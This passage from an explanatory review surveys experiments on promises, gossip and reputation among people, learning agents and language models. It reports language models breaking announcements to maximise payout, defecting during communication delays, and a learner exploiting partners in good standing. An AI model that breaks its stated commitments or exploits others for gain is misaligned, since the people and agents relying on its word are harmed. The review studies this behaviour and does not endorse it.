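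The researchers worked through the possible combinations of announcements instead of having the models write their own. For each combination, they told the model what it and the other players had announced, and the model then chose its action. They instructed it in the prompt to maximise its own payout, and there were no later rounds in which anyone could respond. They asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

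On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The number of players hardly affected this figure, but the choice of model and game did:

| Model | Announcements broken, all games | Public goods game, three players |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 42% |
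| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% |

Some broken announcements hurt no one. In the team project, each player earns 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times their own effort. If a model announces an effort of 5 and the lowest effort announced by anyone else is 2, keeping its word would earn it −4. Lowering its effort to 2 would earn it 2 and leave the others no worse off. Models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the gap may not show how much weight the models gave to the group's interests.

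The public goods game is a clearer test of restraint, because any profitable change reduces what the others receive. Players could announce any contribution from 0 to 5 tokens, and each amount came up equally often. An agent that always gave nothing would break five out of six announcements, or 83%. Four of the nine models broke exactly that share, so the announcement seems to have made no difference to them. Qwen3-30B never broke an announcement in this game. It may have been honest, but it may also have just repeated the number in the prompt, since it rarely changed its effort in the team project either, even when a change would have helped everyone.

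Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of broken announcements and rate how aware the models seemed of breaking them. For most models, most cases scored low, meaning the reasoning left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoff without reflecting on the promise. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the change without mentioning it.

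Assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities to break its word, but also removed much of what makes a promise informative. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who did not intend to cooperate could stay silent, and several did. A model that writes its own messages might likewise announce only what it plans to do, or might use promises to mislead. Shi and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would also break their own, which is plausible, but their experiment can't show it. It does show that many models give little weight to a statement attributed to them when the prompt asks them to maximise their payout.

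Models may keep promises more often when the promises are their own. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok rarely broke their promises in the games with managers that Seyedin and colleagues ran. Agents in those games chose what to say, and breaking a promise could affect how others treated them later.

### Discussion in a shared fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, let models talk freely in a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught and then talk as a group. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

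A full lake can supply 10 tons per agent each month, because the 50 tons left over grow back to 100. Over a year, that gives each agent 120 tons. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average.

Most of the models tested did badly across the fishery and two similar scenarios. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs. Several smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month, so they could not benefit from the discussion, which came after the first harvest.

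When the researchers removed the discussion for the four models that had done reasonably well (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B), overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on catch limits at or below the sustainable level. About 54% of their statements were negotiation, 45% shared information or proposed solutions, and only 1% fell into a category that included excuses and punishment.

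This suggests that the agents were mainly working out a plan. Early in the game, even a selfish agent has good reason to follow one. If the other four take 10 tons each, the fifth could take the remaining 60 tons in the first month, but that is only half of what it would catch by fishing sustainably all year. The temptation to overfish is stronger near the end, when there are fewer future catches to lose.

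In a harder test of the agreement, a new GPT-4o agent joined four others after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and agents' average total catch fell from 66 to 34.8. The original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less in some runs, but not reliably. Their success in those runs is better evidence of restraint than an agreement among agents with identical instructions.

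Piatti and colleagues also gave agents a sentence saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They meant it to encourage the moral principle of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It lengthened survival by four months on average. But *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that most of the benefit came from the number in the sentence, not from the principle. Discussion may help for a similar reason, if one agent works out a safe catch and tells the rest.

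Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed in the fishery that larger models do better and that the added sentence helps weaker ones. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini and found that a stronger model could lead a weaker one to fish more sustainably. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the result on model size and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Reasoning models gave less in Li and Shirado's public goods games, but in a fishery, reasoning helps an agent see that overfishing will hurt it later.

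These replications focused on model size and prompts. Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the runs that had no discussion, so their study doesn't confirm the 22% figure, which comes from four models that are now old.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) provides a separate test using Port of Mars, a game in which five players divide their resources between their own goals and the upkeep of a shared settlement. Groups survived 81% of the time when the agents held a meeting each round and 71% when they didn't. Players spent more on upkeep when they could meet, and upkeep was a major topic of the meetings. Players rarely discussed the "dirty" cards, another way to harm the group, so talk may do little about selfish behaviour that nobody brings up.

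A version of GovSim comes closer to the arrangements that Ostrom and colleagues studied. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write and vote on their own rules, and software carries out the ones they adopt. Agents can use these rules to fine members for excessive catches, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were abundant, this power raised the chance of all five agents surviving by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five and no catch limit could have saved everyone. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from agreeing on rules and how much from enforcing them.

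### Whether the words matter

Messages change the wording of a model's prompt, and that change alone can affect its choices. A rise in cooperation after agents exchange messages therefore doesn't prove that they understood or trusted each other.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs played four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every choice. The researchers mainly measured how often agents switched actions between rounds, which fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Messages also led pairs to choose the mutually beneficial action together more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game.

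Those gains were similar in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game called Harmony, where cooperating scores higher whatever the partner does. Players in Harmony have no temptation to defect, so resisting temptation can't explain the improvement there. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 switched actions 99.8% of the time in Harmony, which lowered its score for no strategic reason. Messages seem to have interrupted this alternation, and that may also explain much of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma.

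To test whether the content mattered, the researchers replayed the same decisions with different text in place of the latest message and calculated expected switching from the models' action probabilities. For Qwen, a real message from the partner reduced expected switching by 21 points more than irrelevant text presented as the partner's message. For Falcon 3, a real message reduced it by 4.4 points and plain irrelevant text by 4.8. Messages cut Granite 3.3's switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but removing only the latest one made almost no difference. The effect may have come from earlier messages, or from the model writing its own.

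These results show how steadily the models played, but a model can also defect steadily. Larger models may also respond more to content. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, four bigger models practised on simpler games before playing the public goods game with punishment. After each practice game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote them a strategic lesson. Agents that received the full sequence of lessons earned 153.6 tokens, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents with no practice. Agents that played the same practice games but received bland advice instead of the lessons earned 251.1. The content of the lessons clearly mattered here and made cooperation harder. Agents cited the lessons as a reason to expect betrayal, even though the last game gave them more time to cooperate.

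### Numbers and slogans

Players can interpret a vague promise in different ways. In the four-player game, someone who says "let's all do our part" could give 12 tokens and claim to have kept their word. If they had promised 20 and given 12, everyone could see that they fell short.

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compared numerical commitments with slogans in a game where a group has to contribute for some time before anyone gets anything back. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, numerical commitments raised cooperation substantially and made it more stable, while slogans helped only a little. People show a similar pattern. In an experiment that Agranov describes, firms that agreed on specific quantities limited competition, but firms that only made general statements about colluding did not.

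Promising an exact amount isn't enough to make an agent keep its promise. In Shi and colleagues' public goods game, the announcements were exact, but several models ignored them. Players in that game couldn't respond to a broken promise. In a repeated game, they can compare what an agent promised with what it gave, and give less the next time. Precise promises are probably most useful when agents can see one another's actions and expect to meet again.

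### When responses arrive late

Checking a promise takes time, and an agent can profit from the delay. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in simulated time. The agents exchanged no messages and chose an action every second for 60 seconds. Each choice took up to 20 seconds to take effect and become visible to the partner.

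Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other followed the opposite pattern.

The payoffs explain the fall. Two cooperators earned 3 points each per second, while an agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. With a 5-second delay, a defector could gain about 10 extra points before retaliation took effect. The prompt described the delay but contained no suggestion to exploit it. One agent interpreted its partner's failure to retaliate as patience and defected again.

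The recovery is harder to explain. Nishimoto and colleagues had given the agents an agreeable personality, so the agents often returned to cooperating soon after defecting. At moderate delays, one defection tended to set off a chain of retaliation. At long delays, replies came so slowly that these chains formed less often. A simple program that usually copied its partner, but defected more as the delay grew, produced a similar curve.

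The recovery may depend on the length of the game. The researchers ran ten trials at each delay and measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds. With a 20-second delay, there was hardly time for a defection, a response and a counter-response before the game ended. A longer game might leave time for such retaliation, and cooperation might stay low.

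## How reputation sustains cooperation among people

Someone who breaks a promise loses little if the only person who knows will never deal with them again. Reputation increases that loss, because other people find out and can respond. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those known to have helped others, so how someone treats one stranger affects how the next stranger treats them.

### The donation game

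In the donation game, a donor can pay c to give a recipient a larger amount b. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each player alternates between the two roles and never meets the same partner twice. The recipient can't repay the donor, so any return has to come from somebody else.

Suppose that a donation costs 5 tokens and is worth 8. Everyone can see what everyone else does, and the players all give until somebody refuses, after which nobody gives again. A player who always gives pays 5 tokens, receives 8 in the next round, pays 5 in the round after that, and so on. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a token in the next round. It is below 1 if the game might end or the player is impatient. Giving is then worth

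−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²).

A player who refuses pays nothing and receives nothing afterwards, which is worth 0. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing if δb is at least c, or

δ ≥ c/b.

In the example, δ must be at least 5/8, or 0.625. At a δ of 0.9, the 8 tokens are worth 7.2 today, so the player gains 2.2 every two rounds, and the whole stream of gains is worth about 11.6. At a δ of 0.5, the 8 tokens are worth only 4, so the player does better by refusing.

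If only the recipient sees what the donor does, later donors can't tell a generous player from a mean one, so refusing saves a player 5 tokens and loses them nothing later, however much they value the future. (This assumes that disappointed recipients don't respond by refusing to help others, which could eventually spread back to the player who first refused.) Gossip can replace direct observation. If every recipient reports honestly, the condition is again δ ≥ c/b. In this model, the recipients' own earnings don't depend on what they report, so they have no reason either to lie or to be honest.

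As in the public goods game, cooperation also collapses if the players know which round is the last. A good reputation brings no benefit after that round, so the last donor refuses. The donor in the round before then has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Even without a known last round, everyone refusing is still an equilibrium.

### Judging a refusal

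In the example above, one refusal ends help for everybody. Refusing only the player who refused would do less damage, but people would then need a way to judge those who refuse that player.

Nowak and Sigmund proposed the simplest rule, image scoring, in 1998. As Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, helping someone raises a player's score and refusing lowers it, no matter who the recipient is. Donors then help anyone whose score is high enough.

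In one example, everyone starts with a score of 0, and donors help anyone whose score is at least 0. Ben refuses Carla, and his score falls to −1. Ann meets Ben next and refuses him, as the rule requires, so her score also falls to −1. Dev then meets Ann and refuses her. Ann has saved 5 tokens by refusing Ben and lost the 8 she would have got from Dev. If she had thought ahead, she would have protected her own score by helping Ben, and Ben would have received help despite refusing Carla.

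Other rules avoid this by also asking whom the act was done to. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that support cooperation even when players make mistakes, and found eight, now known as the leading eight. According to Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, all eight approve of helping a good person, disapprove of refusing one, and approve of refusing a bad person. They don't all agree about helping a bad person, as two of them show:

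| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad person | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad person | Bad | Good | Good |

Under either of the last two rules, Ben is in bad standing after he refuses Carla. Ann can therefore refuse Ben and keep her good standing, and Dev helps her. Ann saves 5 tokens by refusing and loses nothing, so the threat against Ben is credible. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) uses these two rules to test software agents.

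The difference matters more when people make mistakes. If Ben had meant to help Carla but his payment failed, image scoring would set off the same chain of refusals. Under simple standing, Ben could restore his good name by helping the next person he met.

### When observers disagree

The leading eight norms work well if everyone has the same opinion of each player. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this shared opinion as the work of a central authority that updates each player's reputation for the whole population. People who judge for themselves may disagree about a player because they see different events or perceive the same event differently.

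Suppose Ben refuses to help Carla. Dev sees this correctly, but Eva thinks Ben helped Carla. When Ann then refuses to help Ben, Dev thinks she was justified, while Eva thinks she refused a good person. Eva therefore refuses to help Ann when they meet. Dev still thinks well of Ann, and so now thinks badly of Eva. Eva's one mistake has left her and Dev with opposite opinions of Ben, Ann and Eva herself.

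This happens under both simple standing and stern judging. Under image scoring, Dev and Eva would still disagree about Ben, but both would lower Ann's score for refusing him. Considering Ben's reputation protects Ann from unfair blame, but it also lets a mistake about Ben spread to judgments of Ann.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues found in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018) that most of the leading eight norms stop being stable once observers can misperceive what they see. Even where one of the eight takes hold, cooperation can fall considerably if mistakes are common. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) also shows that a single error can lead to many conflicting opinions, but that some cooperation can survive when observers judge privately.

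One remedy is to use a finer scale than good and bad, so that one misread act changes a player's score without reversing the overall judgment of them. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that this can restore stability. Another remedy is for people to share their opinions of each other through gossip. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, cite a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues that calculates how much gossip a population needs for its members to agree enough to sustain cooperation.

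### How people judge

People seem to judge others mostly by what they did, and less by how the people they did it to had behaved. In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, some donors saw only what a recipient had done, while others also saw how that recipient's past partners had behaved. The extra information didn't change how donors treated people who had refused to help a defector. Tateishi and Imada also describe an experiment by Ule and colleagues, in which donors could buy this information cheaply. Among donors who gave conditionally, about twice as many considered only what the recipient had done as used both kinds of information.

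In other experiments, people were more selective and considered the recipient's reputation only if the donor had refused to help. This is a sensible way to save effort, since only a refusal might need excusing. In contrast to Ule's experiment, one by Bolton and colleagues found that cooperation was highest when donors had both kinds of information.

Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate 16 imaginary donors on a scale from 0 to 100. Donors who refused to help a recipient with a good reputation scored 16 points lower than those who refused to help one with a bad reputation. Among donors who helped, the recipient's reputation changed the score by only 4 points. Participants rated a justified refusal as roughly neutral, whereas it counts as good under the leading eight norms.

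The participants' stated choices didn't match these ratings. They were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, and Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. No money was at stake in those choices. The participants also had all the facts in front of them, while the players in the 2001 experiment had to keep track of many people as they played. This may explain why those players used less information.

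### Reputation and the common pot

Indirect reciprocity can also support a public good, if people who don't contribute find it harder to get help elsewhere. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck tested this in 2002 with 114 students in 19 groups of six. In the public goods rounds, each student either put 2.50 Deutschmarks in a pot or kept them, and the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally. In the helping rounds, a donor could pay 2.50 marks to give someone else 4. Each student kept one pseudonym throughout, and donors saw the recipient's record in both games. No two students ever had the chance to help each other.

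Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds first and then eight helping rounds. Contributions fell in those nine groups, as they usually do, but did not decline significantly in the groups that alternated. The alternating groups also earned significantly more from the public goods rounds.

Students who had kept their money out of the pot were more likely to be refused help in the next round. Keeping 2.50 marks left a student 1.67 marks better off than contributing them, because a contributor got back only 0.83. Being refused help lost the student 4 marks. If only the next helping round mattered, contributing would earn a student more if it cut the chance of a refusal by at least 42 percentage points. A smaller cut would be enough if later donors also remembered who had contributed. Refusing also saved the donor 2.50 marks, so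 nobody in these groups had to pay to punish.

All the groups then played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of the groups that there would be no more helping rounds, and contributions fell in those groups but not in the others. This is good evidence that the students were protecting their reputations for later use, although each comparison involved only nine or ten groups.

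### Gossip in place of observation

The students in that experiment had complete and accurate records. Sommerfeld (2008), in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, reports an experiment, first published with three colleagues in 2007, that replaced those records with gossip. The 126 students were in 14 groups of nine. Helping cost a donor €1.25 and gave the recipient €2, the same ratio as in the example above.

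When donors could see a recipient's past decisions, they helped in 65% to 68% of cases. In other rounds, students looked at someone's decisions and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters, and this comment was the only information another donor had about that person. Students wrote more favourable comments about people who had helped more often, and donors who read favourable comments gave more.

Much of the information was still lost along the way. The table uses the trend lines that Sommerfeld fitted to the donors' choices:

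| What the recipient had done | Chance of help, donor saw the record | Chance of help, donor read gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Refused six times out of six | 27% | 48% |
| Helped six times out of six | 79% | 60% |

The trend under gossip was not statistically significant. A perfect record raised the chance of help by 52 percentage points when donors could see it, but by only 12 points when they relied on a comment. By these figures, one more good deed raised the expected help from each donor who saw the record by about €0.17, so the helper recovered the €1.25 after eight such donors. With gossip, recovering it would have taken about 30 donors.

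Comments also influenced donors who could see how the recipient had behaved. Sommerfeld showed some donors a recipient's six actual decisions together with an invented remark, such as "generous player!" or "nasty miser". Donors helped in 75% of cases with a positive remark, 50% with a negative one and 62% without a remark. Between the two rounds with identical records, 44% of participants changed their decision, and most of them followed the remark. Donors paid no detectable attention to the gossip writer's reputation.

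This makes a single malicious comment powerful. In a follow-up with 11 groups of 12 students, donors who saw several comments about the same person were better at directing help to those who had earned it. False gossip should therefore do less harm if most reports are accurate.

### Gossip against punishment

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) compared gossip with fines in *Gossip Versus Punishment*. They had 265 Americans play four rounds of a public goods game online, in groups of four that changed every round. Each player had 10 points per round, and the experimenters doubled whatever the players contributed. Some players could send notes about their group members to those members' next groups for free. Some could fine each other, at a cost of one point for every three deducted. Some could do both, and some could do neither.

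Players contributed 7.4 points a round when they could gossip and 6.4 when they couldn't, a difference just short of statistical significance. The option to fine raised contributions from 6.6 to 7.2, which was not significant. The effects on earnings were clearer. These are the average totals for the four rounds, calculated from the means and differences that Wu and colleagues give:

| | Without gossip | With gossip |
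|---|---|---|
| Without fines | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| With fines | 48.5 | 61.8 |

Players would have earned 40 points if everyone had kept everything and 80 if everyone had contributed fully. Gossip raised earnings by 8.4 points on average, but the table shows a much larger gain in groups with fines (13.3 points) than in groups without them (3.4 points). Players who could gossip used fines less, so gossip seems to have helped largely by replacing an expensive sanction with a free one.

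Everyone then played a trust game without gossip or fines. An investor could send up to 10 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver chose how much to return. Players who had been able to gossip sent 7.9 points, compared with 6.4 for the others, and returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32%. The earlier option to fine made no significant difference to either figure.

The comparison is probably biased towards gossip. Four rounds give fines little time to recover their cost, and contributions under punishment were starting to pull ahead in the last two. The experimenters also had to stand in for players who dropped out, and some of the benefit of gossip may have come simply from players being able to communicate.

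A longer experiment suggests that the benefits of gossip can fade. *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* reports that cooperation rose in three of four versions of a game when the experimenters introduced gossip. The rise was significant only in the version where good reputations were scarce and paid well. Cooperation in that version rose from 21.1% to 32.9%, but the increase didn't last there either.

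### What reputation requires

Reputation depends first on lasting identities, because a player who can easily take a new name can leave a bad record behind. The students in the 2002 experiment couldn't change their pseudonyms, so a refusal stayed on their records.

Records of a person's past behavior must also reach future partners while those partners can still give or withhold help. If only the current partner sees how the person behaves, that partner can reciprocate directly, but strangers who deal with the person later have no warning.

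The reports have to be honest as well. Sommerfeld's students had little reason to lie, because they never wrote about anyone they had been paired with in the helping game. People have more reason to lie when they compete with the person they are gossiping about or want to help a friend. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* found that gossip raises cooperation only if the speaker means to help others.

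Finally, partners have to act on what they learn. If donors help everyone or no one, a good reputation brings no benefit. Donors must also be able to refuse a free rider without damaging their own reputations, which is difficult when others judge them only by the refusal.

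## Reputation and gossip among artificial agents

A public record can change an agent's behaviour in two ways. The agent may treat others according to their records, for example by refusing to help someone who refused a third player. It may also behave better because others will see its own record. Keeping a good record benefits an agent only if enough others use records to decide whom to help. An experiment that compares cooperation with and without a record measures both effects together.

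### Why learning agents ignore a record

In a donation game where a gift costs the donor 5 tokens and is worth 8 to the recipient, every agent might carry a public label showing whether it gave or refused last time. A donor then gains from giving only if a good label brings it more than 0.625 extra gifts later, because 0.625 × 8 is 5. At the start of training, reinforcement-learning agents act at random and ignore labels, so a good label brings no extra gifts. Every gift therefore costs the donor 5 tokens with no return, and the agents learn to stop giving.

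They have no reason to start acting on the labels either. A donor who helps only agents with good labels still loses 5 tokens on each gift and gains nothing by being selective, so it would keep more tokens by refusing everyone. As with free signals, some agents would have to start rewarding good labels at the same time as others started earning them, which rarely happens by trial and error.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues ran into this problem in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), when they gave learning agents public reputation labels in a donation game. According to Lin and colleagues, cooperation did not arise until Anastassacos's team added either agents with a fixed strategy or an extra "introspective" reward. Fixed agents encourage cooperation because they make a good label valuable from the start. If 70% of donors always help agents with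 good labels and refuse the rest, a good label brings an average of 0.7 extra gifts the next time its owner is a recipient. Those gifts are worth 5.6 tokens, slightly more than a gift costs.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) belongs to the same early line of work. Wu and Silva describe these systems as having a central observer that keeps one reputation for each agent and shows it to all the others. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes that observer. Its method, LR2, lets agents learn for themselves how to evaluate the neighbours they meet. But it also rescales each agent's reward by its reputation, so an agent with a bad reputation can lose reward even if nobody refuses to help it.

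### Paying agents for a good name

Wu and Silva use a similar bonus in *Gossip Agents* (October 2026) to study how far gossip needs to travel. In their prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents split into random groups of five in each of 1,000 rounds. Each agent either cooperates with everyone else in its group or defects against them all, and defecting always earns 1 point more. An agent approves of anyone it sees cooperate, and disapproves of anyone who defects while it cooperates. It then averages its opinions with those of other agents within a set distance.

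Agents without reputations learned to defect. Those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, no matter how widely gossip spread. Gossip added little because groups changed so often that agents had soon observed most of the others directly.

The training reward probably explains much of the cooperation. In every round, each agent receives its payoff plus its own reputation, a number between −1 and 1. A steady cooperator with a good reputation gains nearly 1 extra point a round, while an agent that steadily exploits cooperators loses nearly 1. This difference of almost 2 points is larger than the 1 point gained by defecting, so an agent could learn to cooperate even if no other agent looked at its reputation. The result shows that agents will maintain a good reputation when the designer rewards them directly for it, but it doesn't show that gossip alone would give them a reason to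 do so.

The reach of gossip mattered more in Harvest, a small simulated world where ten agents pick apples that regrow only if some remain nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game. Agents with reputations eventually collected over 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for agents without them. Sharing opinions across the whole population produced the largest and most sustainable harvest, but the apples were divided less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad name then became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover.

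The designers decided in advance what counted as good behaviour in Harvest. For instance, an agent lost standing for eating one of the last two apples in an observer's view and gained standing for leaving it. All the gossip was truthful, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents can gain by lying about a rival.

### Tracing a reward back through gossip

Lin and colleagues tried to train an agent to manage its reputation without any bonus. A gift affects the recipient's report, which changes the donor's reputation and therefore how later donors treat the original donor. Those later donors' choices also affect their own reputations. This makes it hard to tell which gift or report produced a reward, a form of the credit-assignment problem that the researchers call influence attribution.

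Their method, the reciprocity gradient, calculates these effects directly. Donors give an amount between 0 and 1, and recipients then publish a number between 0 and 1 about the donor. The number has no built-in meaning. The learner trains as follows:

1. It plays a batch of games with the other agents and stores what they gave and reported.
2. It uses this data to build two models of each agent. One predicts how much the agent gives to a partner with a given reputation, and the other predicts what it reports about a given gift.
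3. It freezes the models and replays the same sequence of pairings, with the models standing in for the real agents.
4. It works backwards from its total reward in the replay, calculating how a small change in each of its own settings would have altered that total.
5. It changes its giving and reporting in the direction that raises the reward. After several such changes, it plays new games with the real agents and updates its models.

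Along the simplest path, the calculation in step 4 gives the return on a slightly larger gift as

benefit × (effect of the gift on the report) × (effect of the report on reputation) × (effect of reputation on the next donor's gift).

Multiplying a benefit of 8 by effects of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 gives a return of 5.76 tokens per unit given, which is more than the cost of 5. If donors ignore reputations, the last effect is 0, so the return is also 0. The full calculation adds up every path, including those that run through other agents' reputations.

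In the main test, the learner shared a world with one agent that never gave and another that gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner had to work out whom to help and whom to praise, and it earned 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Three standard learning methods and LR2 failed in every setting where the best choice depended on the partner. In the main test, LR2 and one of the standard methods gave almost nothing.

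The learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference when each pair could meet only once. The learner still chose whom to help, but it gave everyone the same report. Praise made the generous agent more generous, but the learner had less to gain from that if the two wouldn't meet again.

The method can help a newcomer fit into a community that already uses reputations. But the other agents in these tests followed fixed rules, so the tests don't show that a community of learners would develop reputations. The method also doesn't make the newcomer honest or fair, because the newcomer learns whatever reports and actions raise its own income. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that used stern judging, which approves of refusing to cooperate with agents in bad standing, the newcomer also exploited partners in good standing.

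### Gossip among language models

Language models start with an advantage because they can already interpret praise and criticism. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this is enough to sustain cooperation among nine copies of the same model. Each pair met once, for a total of 36 meetings, and each agent was the donor in four of its eight meetings. The donor could give up 1 unit to provide the recipient with 5. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

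After each decision, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a short message about the donor. The message went into a permanent log that everyone could read. In most runs, the prompt said that the game would continue indefinitely, although the researchers stopped it after 36 meetings. In others, it gave the exact length. The table shows how often donors gave:

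| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues classify the last four as reasoning models. Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, but all of them gave at least 60% of the time with it. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points over five runs. When the agents knew when the game would end, the reasoning models almost always refused to give, as theory predicts.

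Another test varied how much the agents were told to value future rewards. In this game, giving can be worthwhile only if a unit in the next round is worth at least 0.2 units now. In reasoning mode, DeepSeek gave 0% of the time when the prompt set this value at 0.1, 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.99. The figures for o4-mini were 1%, 97% and 98%. GPT-4o Mini gave at least 99% of the time at all three values, so the incentive had no apparent effect on it.

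This qualifies Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning makes models less generous. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the strongest reasoning models gave when giving could benefit them and refused when it couldn't. Kimi fits this pattern less well, since it gave 52% of the time even when future payoffs counted for almost nothing.

The prompts may have contributed to these results, because they included advice on how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini gave every time even without this advice. But in a prisoner's dilemma with gossip, Kimi's cooperation rate fell from 70% to 14% when the researchers removed the advice.

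The prompts also warned donors that the recipient's message would be permanent and might affect how others treated them later. No run included this warning without gossip, so the warning itself could have caused some of the increase. This seems most likely for GPT-4o Mini, which kept giving even when a good reputation could no longer repay the cost.

Gossip also worked in a simulated market, where six sellers chose the quality of their goods and six buyers posted reviews. On a custom order, a seller earned 2 by supplying high quality and 3 by supplying low quality. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% and the share of custom orders from 8% to 95%. GPT-4o Mini's sellers still chose high quality only 13% of the time, and its agents earned no more than they did without reviews. This model's willingness to give in a donation game evidently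 predicted its behavior as a seller poorly. Tewolde and colleagues found much weaker effects of reputation in other games.

### What the words add

Zhu and colleagues tested whether language mattered by letting recipients send only a 0 or a 1. When the prompt didn't say what the digits meant, giving fell from 98% to 20% for o4-mini, from 94% to 10% for Llama and from 73% to 3% for Kimi, but stayed at 99% for GPT-4o Mini.

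In one exchange between two o4-mini agents, the donor refused to give, reasoning that a good signal might bring no benefit because nobody had agreed on what the signals meant. The recipient then sent a 0 to mark the refusal. The model used the obvious code to report on others, but would not give up a unit on the assumption that others would read the code the same way. A word such as "criticism" removes this doubt because each agent can expect the others to understand it.

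When the prompt explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad, four models gave at least 99% of the time. The other four gave less often than they had with open-ended gossip: Llama gave 81% of the time, Kimi 56%, Gemini 47% and Qwen 36%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace language, but their evidence is weak because none of the four drops is much larger than its standard error. The experiment does provide strong evidence that agents need signals with a shared meaning.

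Sentences could still help in ways the experiment didn't isolate. A message can include the reason a donor refused, such as the recipient's bad treatment of others, whereas a 0 makes a justified refusal look the same as a selfish one.

### Silence, slander and lies

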